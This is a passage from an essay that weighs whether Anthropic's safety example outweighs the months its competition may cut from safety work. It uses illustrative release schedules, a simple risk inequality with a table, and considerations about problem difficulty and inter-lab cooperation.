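This could mean that one company adds little to the pace. Suppose three developers each release a model every 21 weeks, seven weeks apart, and every release takes the lead. If one of them didn't exist and the other two kept to their schedules, customers would sometimes wait seven more weeks for a better model. The next release would close the gap, so its absence would have no lasting effect on the pace.

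The same record could also come from companies pushing one another to release models faster. Suppose the two remaining developers release a model every 21 weeks instead of every 30 only because the third keeps overtaking them. Each would then reach its fifth new model after 105 weeks with the third company in the race and after 150 weeks without it, a difference of about ten months that would grow with each later model.

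Epoch AI's count can't distinguish these cases because it covers only the world in which all the companies exist. It also omits models that developers haven't released. Internal schedules would help more. If OpenAI repeatedly brought forward training runs or moved staff from safety to capabilities soon after Anthropic's launches, that would be good evidence that Anthropic had spurred it on. Public launch dates are less useful, since a company can rush out a finished model without doing the research any faster.

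### Weighing better practice against lost time

Anthropic has made an AI catastrophe less likely if its example reduces risk more than its speed increases it. Nobody has measured either effect, so the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic. The company's research and example make developers more careful, which removes a tenth of that risk, or 2 percentage points. But its presence brings dangerous AI forward by six months, and each month of lost safety work adds 0.2 points, or 1.2 in total. The chance of catastrophe falls to 19.2%, so Anthropic has helped slightly. If it had brought dangerous AI forward by ten months, the benefit would have disappeared.

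In general, the company reduces the risk if

*Pf* > *mg*,

where *P* is the risk without it, *f* is the share that better practice removes, *m* is the number of months lost, and *g* is the risk that each lost month adds. The table shows how many months Anthropic could cost the world before it did more harm than good, if *P* is 20%.

| Share of the risk that better practice removes | Each lost month adds 0.1 points | Each lost month adds 0.2 points | Each lost month adds 0.5 points |
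|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 months | 2 months | Less than 1 month |
| 10% | 20 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 25% | 50 months | 25 months | 10 months |

If Anthropic's presence means losing only seven weeks, it helps on balance everywhere in the table except the top right. If it means losing ten months, it does harm throughout the top row, and in the middle row it clearly helps only if a lost month adds 0.1 points. People who agree about Anthropic's conduct can therefore disagree about its effect because they interpret the changes in who leads differently.

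They can also disagree about how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic's *Core views* describes three possibilities: existing methods are largely sufficient, catastrophe is plausible but avoidable with a lot of work, or the problem is essentially unsolvable. A good example helps most in the middle case. If the problem is unsolvable, rivals gain little by copying Anthropic's methods, and the extra months would matter mainly for persuading governments to stop. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, would presumably put it near the top of the table.

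The two sides of the sum also affect each other. If rivals save time by testing less, Anthropic's speed both increases *m* and reduces *f*. Lost months matter only if somebody would have used them for safety. Amodei would add that delay also does harm, because people would wait longer for new medicines and an authoritarian state might catch up.

To account for Zarkesh's worry about cooperation, the calculation needs another term. Suppose an agreement to slow down would halve the 20% risk, and Anthropic's distrust of its rivals lowers the chance of an agreement from 30% to 20%. That adds 1 percentage point of risk, which turns the 0.8-point gain in the first example into a 0.2-point loss. If Amodei's public call for pacing instead raised the chance of an agreement from 30% to 40%, the gain would grow to 1.8 points. Altman endorsed that call the day Amodei made it, which is some evidence that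 it made an agreement more likely, though the two companies had not agreed on a limit by the start of December.
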